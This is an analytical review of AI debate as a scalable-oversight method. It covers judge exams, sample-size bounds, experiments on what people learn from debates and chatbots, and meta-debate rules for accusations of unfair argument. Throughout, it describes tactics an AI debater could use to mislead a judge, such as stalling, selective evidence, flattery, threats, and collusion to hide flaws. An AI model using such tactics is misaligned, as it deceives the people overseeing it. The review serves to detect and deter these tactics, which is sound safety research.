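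Armstrong returned to the problem four months later in *Understanding the important facts* (2017). His exam would reward knowing the air pressure in Antarctica as readily as knowing whether free humans still exist. He proposed that a person understands the important facts about a possible world if no short statement that improves their understanding would radically change their opinion of that world. Someone who approves of a future fails this test if they would change their mind after learning that everyone in it is under the influence of brain slugs.

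He then noticed that a true statement can mislead. For example, the brain slugs might turn out to be a popular kind of hat that stores backup memories. He therefore allowed for short statements that change the person's opinion, as long as further true statements would change it back. This resembles a debate, in which one side raises a problem and the other explains it away, and it could take just as long.

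### Testing the judge before and after a debate

In their one sentence on using exams in debate, Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring what a discussion contributes to a person's understanding by the change in that person's ability to pass exams. A developer could test the judge on random questions before the debate and on fresh ones afterwards. The first test is necessary because a judge who scores 80% after a debate may have scored 80% before it. Fresh questions prevent the judge from listening only for the answers to the first test.

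Kovařík and Carey don't say which questions to ask, or what should happen to a debater if the score doesn't rise. Rewarding both debaters for a higher score, as Armstrong rewards both AIs, would encourage collusion. They could gain by spending the debate on whatever is easiest to teach and not pointing out each other's flaws.

As a diagnosis, the change in score would mean something different for each of the four failures.

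Giving the judge exams during a debate could show which debater is stalling. In the unfair question with ten features that are all 1, Alice has time to reveal only seven. Suppose each exam asks for the value of one of the ten at random, and the judge guesses when they don't know. The judge's expected score starts at 50% and rises by 5 points each time Alice reveals a feature, to 85%, but it doesn't rise on Bob's turns. This works only if the examiner knows which features matter, because Bob's turns would also raise the score if the exam covered the irrelevant features he reveals. A flat score also doesn't prove stalling, since the judge may have found a good argument too difficult.

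Selective evidence can raise the judge's exam score while making their verdict worse, as happens in the debate about the car. When each side has two arguments, the judge hears both facts against the car but only two of the ten in its favour. If the exam covers all twelve facts and the judge guesses the ones they haven't heard, their expected score rises from 50% to 67%. Marking the two kinds of question separately reveals the bias, because the judge's expected score is 100% on facts against the car and 60% on facts in its favour. An exam can also cover matters that nobody debated, such as who was to blame for the unsafe bridge.

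Flattery can make a judge more confident without teaching them anything, so a change in confidence with no change in exam score would be a sign of manipulation. To test for this, some judges could hear Alice's vivid account of the bridge collapse while others hear a dry report of the same facts. If both groups do equally well in the exam but the first is much more confident that the footbridge is unsafe, the storytelling explains the difference. Without such a comparison the sign is ambiguous, because one decisive fact can rightly reverse a verdict and barely affect the score. Threats are harder to detect, because a frightened judge might answer every question correctly and still vote for Alice.

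If Alice and Bob collude to hide a flaw, the judge may still learn a lot from the rest of the debate and so score higher on the exam. Only questions about the flaw can reveal that they hid it. If one question in a thousand concerns the flaw, a 150-question exam has only a 14% chance of including any. The examiner also has to know about the flaw to mark the answer, and could then more simply check whether the debaters report it.

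### How many questions are enough

An exam of moderate length, with questions drawn at random, can estimate how well the judge would do on a set of questions too large for anyone to finish. The judge's true score is the share of the whole set that the judge would answer correctly. If n questions are drawn independently, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability of the exam score exceeding the true score by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

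To be 95% confident that the score is less than 10 points too high, set t to 0.1 and the limit to 0.05. Then n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.1²), which is about 150. If a judge gets 80% of 150 questions right, developers can be 95% confident that the true score is above 70%. Other aims need more questions:

| What developers want to know, with 95% confidence | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The score is less than 10 points too high | 150 |
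| The score is less than 10 points too high or too low | 185 |
| The score is less than 5 points too high | 600 |
| The rise between two exams is overstated by less than 10 points | 300 before and 300 after |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the set, so 150 questions are as informative about a trillion questions as about a million. They hold only if the questions are drawn at random from the set that matters.

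Armstrong's single question can motivate a teacher but can't measure what one person has understood, since someone who knows nothing passes half the time. With one exam per thousand conversations, collecting 150 answers would take about 150,000 conversations. Those answers would measure how well the teacher does on average, but would be almost useless for assessing any particular judge.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, use random sampling to define what it means for a person or machine to understand a subject. The average score over all questions must reach a passing grade, such as 70%, and "ridiculous" answers, which score zero, must be extremely rare. One limit they consider is about 1 in 2,000, which gives a 95% chance of no ridiculous answers in 100 questions. Saying "I don't know" can earn a good score on a question that nobody can answer, but it may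 count as ridiculous on an easy one.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's second condition addresses a weakness in Armstrong's exam. A person could answer 999 of 1,000 questions correctly and miss only the one about whether everyone will be dead. That person would have an excellent average but would not meet the second condition.

Rare errors take far more questions to rule out. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the Chernoff bound, which is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when a score is close to 0% or 100%. (Their appendix compares it with a looser form of Hoeffding's inequality, which would require 300 questions instead of 150.) If someone scores 90% on 100 questions, the true score is at least 81% with 95% confidence. But if someone gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 questions, the true rate of ridiculous answers could still be as high as 1 in 330. With 10,000 questions, that limit falls to about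 1 in 3,300. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions as a rule of thumb for estimating the average score and 10,000 for ruling out ridiculous answers, and they acknowledge that no school test could be that long.

Asking for explanations can shorten the test, because a good explanation shows how someone would answer many similar questions. In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's example, half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. Once a candidate has explained a correct method for multiplying, the examiner can ask only about literature, and each literature question can replace up to four of the original questions in estimating the average score. This works only if the candidate uses the explained method and applies it reliably, which is an optimistic assumption for a tired judge. A debater could also coach the judge to recite an explanation.

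### Who writes the answer key

Debate is meant for questions that lack the trusted answers an exam needs. Armstrong noticed a version of this problem, pointing out that if developers had a list of formally defined questions that people could understand, they could perhaps just have the AI answer them directly.

In his design, the questions test whether a person understands the teacher's updated beliefs, P′. If the teacher is mistaken about the world, the person passes by sharing the mistake. This matters more in a debate, where the two sides defend different accounts. Suppose Alice teaches the judge a coherent but false theory of melting icebergs. The judge might score 90% on an exam that Alice marks and 10% on one that Bob marks. Those scores would show which debater had persuaded the judge, but the verdict already shows that.

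Developers can avoid the problem by running debates on questions they have already settled. They could use exams in those debates to learn which tactics leave judges confident but ignorant, and then watch for the same tactics in other debates. This assumes that debaters can't tell when developers know the answer, and that they behave the same way on unsettled questions, which may be harder to argue about fairly.

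Another possibility is to ask the judge about details that someone can check. For example, an inspector could measure the rust on a bridge even if nobody can settle whether the bridge is safe. If the judge's answers about the rust become less accurate during the debate, something has gone wrong. But a judge who gets every measurement right may still draw the wrong conclusion about safety.

### What people learn from AI debates and explanations

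No published experiment appears to have used exams to police debaters. Most debate experiments test the judge only on the question under debate, so they can't separate learning from persuasion. Liu and colleagues, for example, asked participants a comprehension question about their task, which was to choose the side accusing the real culprit. They didn't test what participants understood about the case, so it is unclear whether the biased speeches left participants worse informed.

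Rahman and colleagues also measured whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the truth. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.272 before debates about COVID-19 claims, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 afterwards, which is slightly better. This is useful evidence that debate doesn't just inflate confidence, though it again covers only the claims under debate.

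Carro and colleagues came closest to an exam by asking some judges about something the debate hadn't covered. In one debate about 1970s US policy on supersonic aircraft, one side said the policy had restricted an existing market, and the other said it had only supported exploratory research. The judge then had to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learnt from the debate that supersonic airliners flew could work out the answer.

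Accuracy was 50.6% on the first subtopic before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards. Judges who answered the debated question itself scored about the same, 57.6%. This suggests that what people learnt carried over, but the 58.4% was not reliably better than guessing, since its margin of error ran from 49% to 67%. Each of the experiment's five conditions had only about 100 people, too few to tell whether an 8-point difference was real. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, with a true or false starting belief written into its instructions, its accuracy stayed at about 51–52%.

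The new question was also narrower than an exam. Carro and colleagues wrote each pair of statements so that one general belief, such as whether supersonic airliners ever existed, pointed to the answer. They told the debaters to argue in line with that belief, so the test shows whether it changed. A judge persuaded by the wrong side would carry the error to the next question. The experiment had no equivalent test after consultancy, so it doesn't show whether debate teaches more than a single adviser does.

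Research on chatbots has gone further in measuring what people learn. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people research a debated topic, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after their research. They added an average of 2.77 new arguments with the chatbot and 2.58 with the search engine, a difference that could be due to chance. The quality of their reasoning was also about the same, at 2.82 out of 4 with the chatbot and 2.85 with the search engine.

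About two thirds of the participants didn't change their opinion, although people typically learned two or three new arguments. People can therefore learn arguments without changing their opinions, and a test of opinions alone would have missed most of this learning. But the experiment had no group that made a second list without doing any research, so some of the new arguments may have come from further thought.

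Yu and colleagues avoided a quiz because its questions might have influenced what people looked up, and because objective tests on contested topics are hard to design. Counting arguments removes the need for an answer key, but it gives a misleading argument the same credit as a sound one, and the count depends on effort. The researchers had planned to subtract the first count from the second, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so the difference would have been meaningless. The researchers also cite experiments by Melumad and Yun with more than 10,000 people, which found that people gained shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web searches.

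*Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) used a similar count for debates that an AI wrote as Japanese rap battles. Participants listed 254 opinions and points before watching and reported 247 new ones afterwards. Those who said they knew least about the subject gained the most, ending with 3.32 times as many points as they started with. A dishonest debater could produce the same result by filling a debate with new but worthless points.

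*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) describes a design better suited to detecting manipulation. People in the United States and India discussed issues such as crime rates and unemployment with a chatbot, and the researchers measured their knowledge and confidence separately before and after. A much larger rise in confidence than in knowledge would be a warning sign of manipulation. Answers on these issues can be marked against official statistics, but many debate questions have no such statistics.

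Even a well-marked exam doesn't show which part of a conversation changed the judge's understanding. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment reveals the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, but not the effect of what is said in it, because the participants shape that themselves. For example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll will have very different conversations with the same rude chatbot. The same problem arises in consultancy, where the judge's questions steer the discussion. To attribute a low exam score to one debater's tactic, developers would have to vary that tactic and keep the rest of the debate the same, as Liu and colleagues did with their biased speeches.

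## Meta-debate on whether a debater is arguing fairly

A low exam score can show that a judge has learnt little, but not which debater is to blame. The judge can consider that question directly in a meta-debate, which is a debate about whether someone in another debate is arguing fairly. For example, if Bob keeps raising distractions in a debate about a bridge's safety, Alice can accuse him of stalling, and the two then argue about his conduct instead of the bridge.

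Kovařík and Carey propose meta-debate in one sentence and caution in the next that a meta-debate may sometimes be harder to judge correctly than the original question. To decide whether Bob's points are distractions, the judge has to know which facts affect the bridge's safety, and a judge who knew that might not need the debate. They don't say who could start a meta-debate or what the loser would forfeit.

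### Which accusations a judge can check

Some accusations are much easier to settle than others. Kovařík and Carey note that software can stop a debater from repeating the same words, but a judge has to decide whether a debater is rephrasing an old point.

| Accusation | What the judge needs to settle it |
|---|---|
| Repeating a sentence | The transcript |
| Cutting a quotation short | The original text around the quotation |
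| Repeating a point in new words | A view on whether both versions mean the same |
| Withholding evidence | The evidence, and some sign that the debater knew of it |
| Using a misleading framework | A view on what matters to the question |
| Arguing in bad faith | Knowledge of what the debater believes or intends |

Suppose Alice quotes an inspector as writing that a bridge "is not safe", but the inspector's sentence continues "for vehicles over 40 tonnes". The judge can confirm the omission in seconds. But if Bob says the bridge is safe as long as it won't collapse this year, and Alice calls that definition misleading, the judge can't resolve the dispute by checking a document.

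Alice can often respond to Bob without accusing him of arguing unfairly. If he has left out a fact, she can supply it. An accusation is most useful when ordinary replies would take too many moves. In the earlier stalling example, Alice needed four of her ten moves to make her case, and answering Bob's three distractions would have taken another nine. If an accusation took two moves and struck out all three distractions when it succeeded, she would need only six moves in total.

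*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a protocol in which a calculation can settle one kind of objection without further argument. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Suppose she says that most of 99 published papers support her. If she counts 50 in favour, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob's objection succeeds and she loses immediately. If she counts 66, at least 17 would have to be wrong, so his objection fails. He then picks one of the 66 papers to dispute, with about a one in four chance of hitting a false claim if she is lying about the majority. The protocol checks only the form of the argument, so it wouldn't catch flattery, and an honest Alice would lose if the true count were 50.

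### Punishing misleading conduct

Irving and colleagues suggest punishing exposed misconduct even if the question then goes unanswered. This rule needs no separate debate. If Bob shortened a quotation, Alice would expose it in an ordinary turn, and the judge would count it against him.

They acknowledge that judges may find part of this unintuitive. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Alice then wins under their rules, but the judge may still be tempted to believe Bob's convincing point.

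A debater's conduct is also weak evidence about whether their answer is correct. Bob may be right that the bridge is safe even though he misquoted the inspector. If he is, and developers reward Alice and also adopt her answer, they will wrongly conclude that the bridge is unsafe. They could instead reward her but discard her answer. Similarly, in Kovařík and Carey's general model of debate, a judge may have the option of ignoring suspicious debates.

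### What the rules have to settle

A full meta-debate needs more rules than this:

- **Who may accuse.** If only the opponent may, colluding debaters will never accuse each other. A judge could also raise the issue, but a judge who has been successfully manipulated probably won't.
- **Whether the main debate pauses.** A pause saves the accuser's turns, but it gives a staller another way to delay. Without a pause, Alice has to spend turns on the accusation that she needs for her case.
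- **What a failed accusation costs.** If it costs nothing, debaters can accuse each other constantly. If it costs too much, they may keep quiet about real misconduct.
- **What stops a regress.** Bob can reply that Alice's accusation is itself unfair, which calls for a debate about the meta-debate.

### A small model of accusations

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the penalty for a failed accusation matters. Suppose an honest debater faces an unfair opponent and wins the ordinary debate with probability w. An accusation succeeds with probability q if it is true and r if it is false, and a successful accusation wins the debate.

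If a failed accusation carries no penalty and the debate resumes, an honest debater who makes a true accusation wins with probability q + (1 − q)w, which is at least w. But if the dishonest debater makes a false accusation, the honest one wins with probability only (1 − r)w. Accusations without a penalty therefore help whichever side makes them.

The table gives the honest debater's chance of winning in this case and under two penalties for a failed accusation, assuming that true accusations succeed 70% of the time and false ones 30%. The milder penalty halves the accuser's chance of winning the resumed debate, and the harsher one makes the accuser lose outright.

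| Who accuses | No accusation | No penalty | Chance halved | Accuser loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | 40% | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| Dishonest debater | 40% | 28% | 49% | 70% |
| Honest debater | 80% | 94% | 82% | 70% |
| Dishonest debater | 80% | 56% | 63% | 70% |

Both penalties work when the ordinary debate favours the dishonest side, as in the first two rows. The honest debater still gains by accusing, but a false accusation now lowers the dishonest debater's chance of winning.

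When the ordinary debate works well, the harsher penalty has the opposite effect. An honest debater who would win 80% of the time has no reason to risk an accusation that succeeds 70% of the time, so real misconduct goes unreported. The dishonest debater, who would otherwise win 20% of the time, can raise that to 30% with a false accusation. The milder penalty doesn't fix this, because a false accusation would still let the dishonest debater win 37% of the time.

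If a failed accusation loses the debate, the honest side gains from accusing only when q > w, and the dishonest side only when r > 1 − w. In the case Kovařík and Carey warn about, the first condition fails because the judge is worse at judging fairness than at judging the original question.

Making accusations easier to check can achieve what a larger penalty can't. Suppose debaters may accuse each other only of shortening quotations, and judges uphold 95% of true accusations and 2% of false ones. The harsher penalty then works even when w is 80%, since 95% is more than 80% and 2% is less than 20%. For a vague charge such as bad faith, q and r might both be near 50%, so the ruling would be close to random, which benefits whoever is losing.

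q and r are fixed in the model, although training would probably make debaters better at both accusing and defending themselves. The penalty also has to benefit the opponent, because otherwise the game would no longer be zero-sum and the debaters could gain by colluding.

### Debates about debates

Argumentation theorists, who study how people should conduct disputes, have met the same problems in human discussions. Krabbe (2002), in *Metadialogues*, asks where ordinary criticism ends and a procedural charge begins, how to stop a regress, and how to protect people from nit-picking without taking away their right to object. His proposed rules work as follows:

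1. Either party may challenge the other's last move as impermissible. The challenger then has to argue for this in a separate dialogue.
2. If the challenger wins, the other party withdraws the move and may make a different one, but can't retaliate by challenging the challenger's previous move.
3. If the challenger loses, the move stands and the challenger has to return to the original subject.
4. Whoever loses the separate dialogue pays its costs.

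Challenges within the separate dialogue follow the same rules, so the regress is still possible. Krabbe hopes the costs will discourage it but admits that a party can avoid losing by starting another challenge one level up before the loss becomes apparent. His only advice to someone facing such an opponent is to abandon the dialogue.

The number of levels of meta-debate could grow quickly. An accusation takes two rulings on average if each ruling leads to another challenge half the time, and ten if 90% of rulings do.

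Limiting the levels of debate is easier with AI debaters than with people. Krabbe says that a top level where nobody may challenge a move "may work for machines", though it seems dogmatic for humans. He also describes an earlier formal system by Mackenzie that avoids debates about legality. When one party makes an illegal move, the other has to point it out, and the move is struck from the dialogue. This works for rules that a program can check, such as a ban on repeating a sentence, but not for a charge that a debater used a misleading framework.

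Melchior (2024) argues that people can't use argument to reach a general agreement on which arguments are rational, because the attempt leads to an infinite regress. For AI debate, this suggests that developers should set the rules of fair argument before any debater accuses another of arguing unfairly, and not leave debaters to argue over the rules from scratch.

### Courts and debating competitions

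Courts and debating competitions already let people object to an opponent's conduct, and they answer the design questions differently:

| System | Does the main dispute pause? | Cost of a failed accusation | What limits further disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection in court | Yes | Usually no fixed penalty | The judge's ruling, subject to later appeal |
| Formal evidence challenge in US high-school debate | Yes | The accuser loses the round | A short, fixed series of appeals |
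| "Theory" argument in competitive debate | No | Often nothing | The end of the round |
| Krabbe's rules | Yes | The accuser pays the costs | Only the costs |

In a jury trial, the judge rules on objections and the jury decides the facts. An AI debate could likewise have one judge rule on conduct and another on the answer, so that a failed accusation didn't affect the verdict. But separate judges wouldn't make unfairness easier to recognise. Krabbe gives the example of a lawyer who is asked where a line of questioning is leading and promises that its relevance will soon be clear. At that point, the judge may not be able to tell whether the questions are a distraction or the start of a good argument.

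Procedural objections can stop unfair tactics or help people escape fair questions, and Krabbe finds ancient examples of both. Aristotle observed that people had become harder to trap with long series of questions because they now asked what the questions had to do with the subject. But in Plato's *Euthydemus*, Dionysodorus sees that he is about to be refuted and starts a dispute about who should be answering the questions. Lawyers can also use an objection to interrupt damaging testimony.

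Evidence rules for American high-school debate come closest to the arrangement the model supports. A debater can formally accuse an opponent of altering a source's words so that its conclusion changes, citing evidence the opponent can't produce, or skipping parts of a passage while claiming to have read it all. The judge then stops the round and examines the evidence. If the accusation is correct, the accused loses the round, and otherwise the accuser does. Debaters can also use their speeches to question the quality of evidence, without stopping the round or risking an automatic loss.

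"Theory" arguments are broader and easier to abuse. In policy debate and related formats, a speaker uses them to argue that an opponent's tactics are unfair and that the judge should reject an argument or even award the speaker the round. Both sides argue the point during their normal speeches, so answering a weak accusation leaves less time for other arguments.

Some debaters try to deter accusations of unfairness by arguing that a debater whose accusation fails should lose the round, which they call a reverse voting issue. The Debate Wiki Archive's *mini-theory file with relevant args for 2k12*, a set of prepared arguments, defends this rule by arguing that opponents will then accuse only when a tactic is really unfair. It also argues that debaters couldn't exploit the rule by being unfair on purpose and defeating the accusation, because a debater who had really been unfair couldn't win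 that argument. But this assumes that the judge always recognises unfairness. If true accusations succeed 70% of the time, an unfair debater defeats the other 30% and wins those rounds.

Debaters can use the rule against unfair play to stall. Critics of such penalties say that teams that rely on a dubious tactic prepare detailed defences of it, argue that the accuser should lose for making the accusation (a "reverse voting issue"), and win when the accuser runs out of time to answer every point.

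Some judges respond by discouraging theory arguments or refusing to hear them. DebateDrills' *Theory Debates*, a coaching guide, tells debaters to reconsider such arguments if a judge may refuse to vote on frivolous ones. On another coaching site, Ethos Debate, a debater recalls planning to make theory arguments even though the judge had ruled them out before the round. These accounts show that people abuse fairness accusations or fear such abuse, but not how often it happens.

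A refusal to hear accusations also protects people who are arguing unfairly. The philosopher Scott Aikin and a co-author criticise a proposal by Beth Innocenti that would let people halt some meta-discussions. They object that nobody can be penalised for losing a discussion that never finished, and that there is no principled way to limit the refusal to particular cases. They add that an audience is more likely to think halting the discussion has damaged the argument than improved it.

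### Letting debaters block questions

A debater could also protect the judge without accusing anyone, by blocking questions on which it expects people to be biased. Buhl and colleagues suggest this in their safety case for debate because they think judges' random mistakes should even out during training, but not their systematic ones. They list the idea among open problems and don't specify a protocol.

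Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the safety case, develops a version of meta-debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he doesn't trust the judge, and he answers any of them that the debate reaches. The rules limit this set to a small fraction, ε, of all questions so that he can't overrule the judge whenever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up even if the judge were wrong on any set of questions within that limit.

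Bob must not choose the set after seeing how the debate goes. Irving therefore uses a copy of Bob saved before the debate, as in cross-examination, to decide whether to reject each question. Developers reset the copy every time so that its answers can't depend on earlier ones, and they test it on random questions to check that it stays within the limit. But this requires Bob to work out in advance which questions people will get wrong.

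The limit on Bob's rejections also depends on which questions developers count. Suppose people get 1% of the questions they normally face wrong, but trained debaters steer the debate so that 60% of the questions reaching the judge come from that 1%. If Bob may reject 1% of the questions that reach the judge, he can reject only one in sixty of those that people get wrong. If he may reject questions that make up 1% of the normal mix, he can reject them all, but developers may not know what the normal mix is.

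A high limit can also make an honest Alice lose. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai pointed out that if Bob can choose which questions to reject after seeing the main question, he could use his whole allowance on the subject under debate. With a limit of 1% and a million possible questions, Bob could reject 10,000, which might include every question about the bridge.

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no trusted answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. He said developers could also raise ε until debate stopped being useful, then lower it slightly, but acknowledged that this method bases the limit on competitiveness rather than safety.

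### What experiments have tried

No published experiment appears to have tested meta-debate, in which debaters can accuse each other of unfair argument and a judge rules on the accusations. As a result, q and r have not been measured for AI debate. Developers could estimate these values by planting shortened quotations in some debates and having debaters make both true and false accusations.

Existing experiments mostly leave fairness to the judge. The judge's instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) forbid crediting the same argument twice. Kenton and colleagues told a judge to ignore persuasive language. They also told it to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, because the solver might cite results that didn't exist. This last rule is fairly easy to apply, but a judge following it will also reject correct solutions that cite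 real theorems without proof.

Debaters have had little opportunity to raise procedural complaints. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning, but also to use persuasive rhetoric and treat winning as the main objective. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the debaters spoke in a fixed order without interruptions, and only the judge could raise issues outside the argument. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) adds a moderator to a debate between AI models, but only to decide when to stop and what the final answer is.

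*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions a method used in training on mathematical proofs, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This could discourage false objections, and stopping at the second critic avoids a regress. However, the second critic assesses whether the objection is correct, not whether anyone argued fairly.

An accusation helps only if the judge investigates it. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic's opening message led one Qwen judge to check different things, and the share of its errors that came from taking shortcuts fell by 26 percentage points. The gpt-oss judge deferred to the critic instead. It showed signs of checking in 35% of its wrong verdicts after consultancies but in none of its wrong verdicts after debates. Such a judge might uphold false accusations almost as readily as true ones.
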